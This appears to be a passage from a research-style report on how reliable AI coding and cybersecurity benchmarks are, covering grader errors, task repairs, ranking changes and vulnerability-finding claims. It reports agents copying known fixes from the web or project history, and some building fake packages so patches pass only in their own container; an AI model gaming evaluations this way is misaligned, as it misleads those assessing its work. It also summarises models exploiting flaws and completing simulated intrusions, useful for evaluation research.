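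Other estimates depend on what counts as broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that 15% to 24% of tasks are unsolvable. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, repaired or removed 480 tasks (66%). But for 228 of those, they changed only the grading files or added a fact about the environment, and some of these changes may never have affected a verdict.

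Dan's team and OpenAI both found widespread problems with the benchmark, although they had opposite incentives. Most of Dan's team work for Scale AI, which made the benchmark and had little to gain from finding fault with it. OpenAI did stand to gain, since overly strict tests lower its models' scores.

### Graders that err in both directions

Datacurve, a startup with its own coding benchmark, DeepSWE, tested how often SWE-Bench Pro's graders are wrong. It drew 30 tasks at random, ran ten model configurations three times on each, and had a language model judge whether each patch solved the task. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that the graders accepted wrong solutions 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time.

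The two figures are almost certainly shares of all the attempts reviewed, because they add up to 32.5% and the same article gives an overall error rate of 32%. The wording suggests that the graders passed 8.5% of the wrong solutions and failed 24% of the correct ones, but the overall error rate would then have to lie between 8.5% and 24%. If the figures are shares of all attempts, the graders failed 24 correct patches and passed 8.5 wrong ones in every 100, which makes the average score about 15.5 points too low.

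This estimate is rough. A faulty test affects every attempt at its task, so 900 attempts at 30 tasks contain much less information than 900 separate tasks would. The judge was a language model, and its mistakes count as grader errors. Datacurve reports far lower rates, 0.3% and 1.1%, for its own product, DeepSWE, and benefits from the contrast.

The errors auditors find also depend on what they examine. OpenAI's first audit covered tasks that a model often failed, so it was likely to find overly strict tests. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) instead started with 11,041 patches that had passed, taken from the top thirty submissions to the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. They used language models to write tests for code that the existing tests did not reach. They then had models write plausible but wrong patches, and added tests to catch those.

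The new tests rejected 2,184 of the patches (19.8%), and the thirty scores fell by an average of 14.6 points. In one Django task, 25 patches had passed the old tests even though they fail when a database password is a number instead of text. Some of the new tests may be too strict, because the researchers used a majority vote of three language models to decide which alternative patches were valid.

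The two audits are compatible, because the same benchmark can reject correct patches on some tasks and accept wrong ones on others. Neither audit alone gives the right score.

### Answers within the agent's reach

Benchmarks built from public projects have a further weakness, because the real fix is already online. Cursor, which sells a coding product and its own model, Composer, used an auditing agent to read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that Opus 4.8 found the fix on the web in 57% of the attempts and in the project's stored history in 9%. It retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful attempts.

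Cursor then reran the benchmark with the history removed and the network closed, except for sites that supply software packages. Opus 4.8 at maximum effort fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Opus 4.6 lost less than a point. On a test of this size, two ordinary runs of the same agent seldom differ by more than about 3 points.

Cursor did the same with SWE-bench Multilingual, for 18 combinations of model and effort. The table shows six of them.

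| Model and effort | Standard (%) | Restricted (%) | Drop (points) | Place among the 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, maximum | 91.16 | 82.03 | 9.1 | 1st, then 1st |
| Opus 4.7, maximum | 84.80 | 80.47 | 4.3 | 3rd, then 3rd |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.15 | 71.60 | 7.5 | 9th, then 18th |
| GPT-5.4, xhigh | 79.00 | 75.20 | 3.8 | 10th, then 11th |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 77.80 | 74.40 | 3.4 | 11th, then 13th |
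| Opus 4.6, maximum | 76.33 | 76.06 | 0.3 | 15th, then 8th |

All 18 scores fell. Chance could explain a 3-point drop in any one score, but not a drop in all of them. Closing the network also cuts off documentation and other legitimate help, so a small drop doesn't prove that a model was copying. The results are hard to dismiss as marketing for CursorBench, the private benchmark that Cursor promotes as an alternative to public ones, because Cursor's own model had the largest drop on SWE-Bench Pro.

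Agents often copy fixes that they could have written themselves. Opus 4.8 passed about 55% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks after retrieving the fix, but its score fell by only 14 points under the restrictions. If the restrictions didn't affect its other successes, it solved about three quarters of those tasks without the fix. Dan and colleagues tested a frontier model that had passed 351 tasks after copying fixes from GitHub. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them (68%). The other 114 accounted for 16 points of its original score.

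Zheng, Shang and colleagues made another corrected version, *SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, which blocks sites that host code, hides test files and revises 102 tasks. According to Dan and colleagues, 186 of one model's passes became failures once the leaks were closed, and 15 failures became passes. If the comparison covered all 731 tasks, the model's score fell by 23 percentage points.

How much an agent copies depends on the setup as well as the model. Datacurve found that Opus 4.6 had read the fix from the project's history in about a quarter of its reviewed passes, while GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did. But Opus 4.6's score barely fell in Cursor's rerun. The model may have been able to solve those tasks without copying, or Cursor's prompt may have led to less copying. Jain saw more attempts to find the answer when the prompt told the model to keep working without stopping. In *Dissecting model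 behavior through agent trajectories* (2026), adding explicit instructions about Git, the software that stores a project's history, raised the SWE-Bench Pro scores of all four Qwen models tested. Two evaluators who both leave the history in place could get different scores because of one sentence in the prompt.

Epoch AI and CAIS already block both routes in their own tests. Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because of copied solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

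Solutions can pass when they shouldn't even if the network is closed. When agents in Dan and colleagues' tests couldn't download a software package, some made a fake version outside the files included in the patch. Their solutions passed in the container where the agent had worked but failed in a clean one. The new version of the benchmark therefore grades every patch in a fresh container.

### Repairs to Terminal-Bench

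In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) audited Terminal-Bench 2.0, which its makers had checked extensively before release. One agent gathered user reports, task files and old trajectories. A second looked for faults and proposed repairs, and a third ran the reference solution and challenged the diagnosis. Human maintainers made the final decisions.

Version 2.1 of the benchmark revises 28 of the 89 tasks. In 16 of them, the instructions didn't match the tests. Twelve relied on outside resources that had since changed, such as a software package or a web page, and eight had environment problems such as too little memory. Some tasks had more than one fault. Z.ai, which develops the GLM models, had already identified problems in 11 of the 28.

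The researchers then ran 19 agents on both versions. The average success rate rose from 5% to 80% on the polyglot-c-py task and from 0% to 53% on sam-cell-seg. The changes on the 28 tasks raised the average total score by 4.2 points, and five tasks contributed 3.4 of those points. Some success rates fell. On the overfull-hbox task, a broken setup had let wrong answers pass, and fixing it lowered the rate from 53% to 37%.

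After the tasks were repaired, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code gained 12 points, the most of any agent, according to Terminal-Bench's release note. The two weakest agents scored lower, probably because 19 of the repaired tasks are hard and weak agents rarely solve them in either version.

Bjarnason and colleagues measured a median standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks, which corresponds to about 3.6 points on 89 tasks of the same kind. The average effect of the repairs is therefore about as large as the ordinary variation between single runs, but extra runs on version 2.0 would not have revealed it. The largest of the 19 changes, a gain of 12 points, is well outside that variation, although it probably includes some luck.

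The ranking barely changed. No agent moved more than three places, and the rank correlation between the two versions was 0.958 (95% confidence interval 0.881 to 0.979), where 1 means an identical order.

Version 2.1 may still contain faults. The automated audit had found 20 of the 28 tasks on the final repair list and flagged 15 others that weren't on the list. The maintainers fixed another 19 tasks for Terminal-Bench 4.0.

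Two reasonable repairs of the same task can also produce different scores. Where instructions and tests disagreed, Z.ai changed the instructions to state what the tests check, which gives the agent part of the answer. Buchanan and colleagues more often changed the tests to accept any correct solution. Dan and colleagues edited instructions but discarded tasks with faulty tests. Scores on a repaired benchmark should therefore be reported with a version number, just like scores on the original.

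### When the order changes

Suppose system A leads system B by g points, and a correction changes their scores by c_A and c_B. B overtakes A if

c_B − c_A > g

A large correction can leave the ranking unchanged if it affects every system about equally. On Terminal-Bench, an agent's new score was roughly 1.04 times its old score plus 2.1 points, so most agents rose by similar amounts.

The leading scores on SWE-bench Verified were much closer together, and the stronger tests affected some more than others. These are the top four in Yu and colleagues' audit.

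| System | Original tests (%) | Stronger tests (%) | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8 | 62.2 | 1st, then 5th |
| Live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4 | 65.4 | 2nd, then 1st |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8 | 61.2 | 3rd, then 8th |
| EPAM with Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8 | 63.8 | 4th, then 3rd |

The first two systems were 1.4 points apart, and the new tests lowered one's score by 4.6 points more than the other's. A 1.4-point lead was not good evidence that TRAE was better, so part of this reshuffle happened because the order was already uncertain. Much smaller corrections can also change the rankings. *UTBoost* (2025), an earlier project by some of the same researchers, strengthened the tests for only 10 of the 500 tasks and repaired the program that reads test results. Together, these changes altered 11 of 45 places on the leaderboard at the time. The top two systems,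 which had been 0.8 points apart, ended up tied.

Corrections can change the order much more if faults affect most of the benchmark. SciCode tests scientific programming with multi-step problems, and a model has to pass every step to solve a problem. Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026) found in *SciCode-Verified* that 58 of the 64 problems they kept had faults that reject correct answers. After they corrected these faults, the scores of twelve models rose from 9–27% to 69–92%.

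Seed 2.1 Pro led the original by one problem but came sixth on the corrected version, where GPT-5.6 Sol came first, eight problems ahead of Seed 2.1 Pro. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is only about 0.3. The original ranking depended on the few problems that models could pass despite the faults, so it contained little information about the rest. Most of the scores come from single runs, which adds to the change in ranking. Some of the rise in scores may also come from easier tasks, since many corrections state a convention that models previously had to guess.

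A correction can also raise some systems' scores and lower others. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) corrected a set of database-query problems, after which 12 of 16 agents scored higher and four scored lower. One agent, CHESS, rose from 62% to 81%, and the ranking changed substantially.

Leaked answers are especially likely to change how models rank, because models differ so much in how often they look for them. In Cursor's results on SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2.5 led Opus 4.6 at maximum effort by 2.8 points but trailed it by 4.5 points after the leaks were closed.

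DeepSWE uses new tasks to avoid leaks. Epoch AI explains that their authors write them from scratch and never add the solutions to the original projects, and that the graders check what the code does instead of how it is written. VentureBeat reports that GPT-5.5 scored highest at 70%, ahead of GPT-5.4 at 56% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 54%. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39% on SWE-Bench Pro but 0% on DeepSWE. VentureBeat suggests that easier and possibly contaminated tests had inflated the scores of such models. But DeepSWE's reference solutions add 668 lines of code on average, compared with 120 for SWE-Bench Pro, so the drop could also be due to greater difficulty. Telling the two explanations apart would require rerunning the same tasks with the leaks closed.

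Corrections can also leave the best systems almost tied. On the 642 tasks of SWE-Bench Pro V2, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 99.1%, a difference of two tasks. Dan and colleagues warn against treating such small gaps as differences in ability. Their method may also slightly favour Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, because they studied those models' failures to find faulty tasks. This made them more likely to notice a test that wrongly rejected a patch from either model than one that wrongly rejected another model's patch.

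## Do outside tests confirm developers' claims about finding vulnerabilities?

Outside tests support developers' claims that recent models are much better at exploiting known vulnerabilities. Support is weaker for claims about finding unknown ones, because few tests hold the amount of searching constant, count false reports and give the model no hints. The best-documented case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 but gave only to selected organisations, so most outsiders could not test it.

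### What counts as a success

Developers often cite three public security benchmarks. Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, in which a model must break into a purpose-built system and retrieve a hidden text called a flag. *CyberGym* (2025) has 1,507 tasks based on past flaws in 188 open-source projects. In the usual version, the model gets a description of the flaw and must reproduce it with an input that crashes only the vulnerable version. ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model also gets the official fix, and the grader checks how many of 16 capabilities it demonstrates (Lee and Brumley, *ExploitBench*, 2026). These range from reaching the faulty code, the lowest, to running code of the attacker's choice, the highest.

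CyberGym and ExploitBench therefore measure what a model can do with a flaw someone else has found. The appendix to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) shows that the number of attempts behind a score also varies. The table includes three of the developers' own tests: Anthropic's SCONE-bench, which uses smart contracts (programs that hold digital money), and two sets of tasks from OpenAI.

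| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Attempts behind the usual score |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Retrieve a flag | 1 |
| CyberGym | Crash the vulnerable version only | 1 |
| ExploitBench | Demonstrate up to 16 capabilities | Best of 3 |
| SCONE-bench | Take money from a contract in a simulation | Any of 8 |
| OpenAI's competition tasks | Retrieve a flag | Any of 12, estimated from 16 |
| OpenAI's simulated networks | Complete an attack | Any of 16 |

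A model with a 10% chance of success per attempt would score 10% with one attempt, 57% with eight and 81% with sixteen, so scores based on different numbers of attempts can't be compared directly.

### Reproducing a flaw from a description

Anthropic reported CyberGym scores of 83.1% for Mythos Preview and 66.6% for Claude Opus 4.6, according to VentureBeat. Epoch AI uses 74% for Opus 4.6, following a note in a later Anthropic system card. That revision cuts Mythos Preview's lead from 16.5 points to about 9. The run-to-run standard deviation on 1,507 tasks is at most about 1.2 points, so chance can't explain the 7-point difference between the Opus 4.6 scores, and the setup or the grading probably changed.

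Mythos Preview also scored 100% on Cybench. The outside results from Princeton HAL can't confirm this because they cover models from early 2025. The best of those models solved 25% of the tasks in a single run.

An outside audit of CyberGym suggests that its scores include some successes on the wrong flaw. Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, ran GLM-5.3 once on all 1,507 tasks. The model had up to four hours per task and could test any number of inputs on the vulnerable version before submitting one. It passed 85.3% of tasks under the benchmark's rule.

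The researchers then checked whether each crash came from the flaw in the task's original crash report. Of the 1,286 passes, 89 involved a different flaw, and 10 more had too little evidence to tell. Counting only confirmed matches lowers the score to 78.8%. In one task, the model triggered a different flaw in the same font-processing library and passed because the repaired version also fixed that flaw.

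The grader can also reject a correct answer. Twenty of GLM-5.3's submissions triggered the intended flaw but failed because the fixed version also crashed. Ding and Wu judged the materials inconsistent in 338 tasks (22.4%). In 205 of these, the fixed version still contains a flaw that fits the description. In another 110, the description and the fix refer to a different flaw from the one in the crash report, so a model can fail the stricter test even if it follows the description correctly. A language model made many of these judgements, and nobody has independently validated its judgements of the crashes, so 78.8% is an estimate.

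The security company depthfirst reports in *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* that several companies now claim more than 90% on CyberGym. It argues that the difference between 90% and 95% may reflect tuning to the benchmark. Ding and Wu's results support that caution, because the choice of rule alone moved one model's score by 6.6 points.

### Searching without a description

Some of the researchers behind CyberGym have built a harder benchmark from the same kind of data. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a whole project without saying what is wrong with it. The agent has to find a flaw, prove it by triggering a crash, and write a patch that stops the crash without breaking the project's tests. In an easier version, the agent gets the crash and only has to write the patch. The table shows success rates on 920 tasks. Each task had a limit of 90 minutes and, except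 in the last row, $10.

| Model | Patched a flaw it was given (%) | Found and patched any flaw (%) | Patch also fixed the recorded flaw (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 65.9 | 22.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0 | 43.8 | 20.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.1 | 37.9 | 15.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no cost limit | 85.8 | 62.6 | 26.2 |

All three models patch a known flaw at similar rates but differ widely when they have to find one. Much of that difference depends on the budget. GPT-5.4 leads Opus 4.6 by 28 points when both have a $10 limit per task, and removing the limit for Opus 4.6 alone closes most of the gap. Opus 4.6 costs more per token, so it reaches the limit after fewer tokens.

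About two thirds of GPT-5.4's successes were for flaws other than the recorded one. Shi and colleagues count these as valid, which makes sense for a defender who wants to fix as many flaws as possible. For the chance that a model would catch a particular flaw, the relevant figure is in the last column, where no model exceeds 27%.

### Several scores for one exploit test

On ExploitBench, Lee and Brumley ran each model three times per flaw, with up to 300 turns per run, and combined the best results. Mythos Preview achieved code execution on 18 of the 41 flaws (44%). None of the eight publicly available models did so in the standard setup, although GPT-5.5 did on one flaw when run in Codex.

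Among the 18 flaws, Mythos Preview succeeded in a median of two of the three runs. That implies 28 to 44 successes in 123 runs, or a single-run success rate of 23% to 36%. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives a higher figure of 21 flaws (51%), which combines the standard runs with three more in which the software prompted the model to keep going or wrap up. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 vs Claude Mythos for Cybersecurity* quotes OpenAI's figure of 74.2% for the same model, which is probably the average share of the 16 capabilities. All these figures are correct, but one company's 51% and another's 74.2% measure different quantities.

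The benchmark comes from outside Anthropic. Cheng and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, say that the company ran all the Claude models itself and sent the results and transcripts to Lee and Brumley, who verified them. This guards against misreported results, but it is not a replication.

Anthropic also ran Mythos Preview on *ExploitGym*, a set of 898 flaws that gives the model two hours to achieve code execution. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 and GPT-5.5 on 120. If the two models were equally good, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. The time limit may have affected the gap, however. Lee and Brumley note that some models fit about eight times as many turns as others into the two hours. The scores also depend on what counts as success. Mythos Preview captured 226 flags in total, but the 157 successes exclude 69 cases in which it did not use the flaw it had been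 given.

ExploitBench may already be too easy for newer models. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it, according to Gooding in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

### What Anthropic claimed for Mythos Preview

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026) said that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. It also said that the model had identified thousands of serious vulnerabilities and that over 99% of them were still unpatched, so outsiders could not check most of the evidence. Anthropic published cryptographic fingerprints of some reports, which will let it prove later that it already had them, but not that they are correct.

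The clearest numerical result comes from a test of exploitation, in which Anthropic gave its models known crashes in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine and asked for working exploits. Mythos Preview produced 181, while Opus 4.6 produced two in several hundred attempts. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that Mythos Preview made 250 attempts, five at each of 50 crashes, so its success rate was 72.4%. Luck can't explain the difference between 72% and less than 1%. But Anthropic ran the test itself, with some of Firefox's defences removed, and nobody outside the company has replicated it.

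Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June by combining about fifteen benchmarks into one index. It found that Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the previous trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Since most of these benchmarks measure exploitation, Epoch AI concluded that the jump in exploitation ability was real. The index uses scores published by others, many of them developers, so it tests whether the claims are consistent with each other, not whether rerunning each benchmark would give the same score.

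Epoch AI found the gain in discovering vulnerabilities much harder to judge. The number of serious vulnerabilities published by 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in free usage through Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to the model. Older models might have found many of the same vulnerabilities with that much free usage. Carlini and colleagues themselves say that the older Opus 4.6 found serious vulnerabilities almost everywhere they looked.

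The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already scanned their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor vulnerability and reported four false ones. This shows that Mythos Preview added little after the other tools, but not how it would have compared with them on code that none of them had scanned.

One of Anthropic's internal tests comes closer to a fair comparison, because each model had one run at each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source projects. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes in the two least severe categories, a little over twice as many as Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which caused about 250 to 275 each. In the most severe category, Mythos Preview took full control of ten programs, while the older models took full control of none. The test did not control for the cost of each run, and a crash is not always a new vulnerability.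 Still, the pattern fits Epoch AI's conclusion that exploitation improved more than discovery.

A more recent outside evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, reports results on FrontierCyber, in which models must find unknown flaws in real software and hardware and exploit them to reach a set objective. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of easy, 30% of medium and 39% of hard challenges, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any "elite" challenges. These results support a large improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, but they don't measure finding flaws separately from exploiting them.

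### Giving smaller models the flawed code

AISLE, the security company behind HoF-Bench, challenged the idea that finding the vulnerabilities Anthropic had showcased required a model like Mythos Preview. It gave some of them to other models and, according to Epoch AI, found that even some small open models could recognise several. AISLE's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* divides the work into stages, including scanning a large codebase for functions worth examining, spotting what is wrong in the right code, and sorting true reports from false ones. A model that recognises a flaw when given the right code has passed only the second of these.

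The first stage is harder because most code contains no serious flaw. Suppose a model flags 80% of flawed files and 5% of sound ones. In a project with 1,000 files, one of them flawed, it would flag about 50 sound files, so fewer than 2% of its reports would be correct. If a second model also flagged 80% of flawed files but only one sound file in 1,000, almost half of its reports would be correct. On a test that contains only flawed files, both models would score 80%.

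Anthropic's own method also pointed the model at single files. The software had Claude rate each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain a flaw, then started a separate agent on each, beginning with the highest-rated. A final agent checked whether each reported flaw was real and important. But Anthropic did not know in advance which files were flawed, so it had to pay for the unsuccessful runs and deal with their false reports.

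AISLE's result is therefore good evidence that small models can recognise some of these flaws, but weak evidence that they would have found them. A fair replication would give the small model the whole project and the same budget, and count all its reports. It would also use flaws that are not yet public, since newer models may have been trained on descriptions of the old ones. AISLE also has a commercial interest in customers believing that the surrounding system matters more than the model.

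### Tenable's 500 hours

Tenable, which took part in Project Glasswing, had eleven security specialists test Mythos Preview for a month, using more than 500 hours and 40 billion tokens. Tenable's *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that the number of issues and their severity rankings varied by as much as 30% between runs, even with the same prompt.

Tenable doesn't say how many times it repeated a scan or how many of the same issues the repeat scans found. The 30% figure is best read as a warning that one scan's total is unreliable, not as a measured standard deviation.

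Tenable found the output noisy and says only a fraction of the findings were true exposures. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that also took part, found the model's reports clearer and quicker to check than those of earlier models. Anthropic says Cloudflare's team considers the model's false positive rate better than that of human testers. The accounts may differ partly because the companies used different standards. Tenable excludes a genuine coding error if an attacker can't reach it or another defence already blocks it, but a team fixing its own code may still want to repair it.

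Tenable sells conventional security scanners and recommends keeping such tools at the core of a security programme, with models like Mythos Preview as an addition. That conclusion suits its business, but the variation it reports agrees with the results from other models. Tenable also reports that one analyst used more than 10 billion tokens in a month, which cost $41,700, or about $500,000 a year. That does not include the time specialists spent checking the results.

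### A count of flaws is not a rate

By May 2026, Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in open-source projects, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The model rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, had checked 1,752 of those. They found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real and that 1,094 (62.4%) deserved a high or critical rating.

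Anthropic multiplies 6,202 by 62.4% to predict nearly 3,900 serious vulnerabilities. This assumes that the checked reports are typical of the rest. Echo, a software security company, warned that the reports sent for review were unlikely to be a random selection, according to Help Net Security. If reviewers received the most convincing reports first, the share of serious vulnerabilities among the rest would be lower. Across all severity levels, outsiders had checked 1,900 reports, leaving 21,119 unchecked.

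The severity ratings looked less reliable as more people checked them. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that experts hired by Anthropic had agreed exactly with the model's severity rating on 89% of 198 reports. In the May figures, only 69% of the real vulnerabilities that the model had rated high or critical were still rated that way after review. Echo checked 27 that had received public identifiers and found that 14 had a different severity from the model's, 13 of them lower. Only one of eight "critical" ratings stayed critical. Severity depends on how people install and use a program, and its maintainers know more about that than a model can infer from the source code.

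Even a fully verified total would not show how good a model is at finding flaws, because a team can double its total by scanning twice as many projects. Anthropic says it scanned more than 1,000 projects, while Help Net Security says 281, so the 23,019 reports could average fewer than 23 per project or about 82. Nobody knows how many flaws the projects contain, so the total also can't be used to calculate recall, the share of those flaws that the model found.

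A more useful figure is the cost of each confirmed flaw. If a run costs c and produces r reports on average, a share v of the reports are real, and checking one report costs h, then

cost per confirmed flaw = (c + r × h) / (r × v)

Carlini and colleagues spent just under $20,000 on 1,000 runs on the operating system OpenBSD, or about $20 each, and got "several dozen" findings. If that means 40, they got one finding per 25 runs. If 90.6% of findings are real, each confirmed flaw costs about $550 in runs plus the cost of 1.1 checks. If 14% are real, the share that Semgrep measured for Claude Code in 2025, each costs about $3,600 plus the cost of seven checks. Two models with the same number of findings can therefore differ greatly in value.

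The model found the most serious OpenBSD flaw, which had gone unnoticed for 27 years, in a run that cost less than $50. Carlini and colleagues note that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody knew which run would succeed. The $20,000 total is closer to the cost of finding the flaw, although it also paid for the other findings. One success in 1,000 runs also doesn't mean that the model had a 0.1% chance of finding the flaw, since it was examining other files in most runs.

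### Repeated break-ins at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has repeated its tests of some of the same models. Its cyber ranges are simulated networks where an agent must carry out a whole attack. They measure intrusion rather than detection, because an agent can succeed with one working route through a network even if it misses every other flaw.

In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported a significant improvement on simulated cyber attacks. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested completed a 32-step attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version did so in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. GPT-5.5 also succeeded in 3 of 10. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* notes that the network had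 no active defences.

Ten attempts are enough to show that a model can complete the attack, but too few to rank models precisely. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, a difference at least as large as 3 versus 6 successes out of ten would occur about 37% of the time. Epoch AI thinks the newer version is stronger, partly because of its results on other benchmarks. It also thinks that confusion between the two versions explains why some people saw no advantage over GPT-5.5.

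AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) reports a much more consistent result. Both OpenAI models took over a hardened network without help in every completed run, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. How strongly this shows that the newer models are reliable depends on the number of runs, since five successes out of five are compatible with a true success rate as low as 55%, and ten out of ten with 74%. The result also excludes runs that did not finish.

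The test conditions limit how far the results apply to real attacks. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the agents more access at the start than AISI intended. The success rate could be lower on a correctly configured network or one with defenders.

AISI thinks the result supports OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cybersecurity risk. Under OpenAI's definition, a model qualifies for that level if it can develop working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from only a high-level goal. The range result bears more directly on the second criterion, because it comes from one simulated network rather than many real systems.
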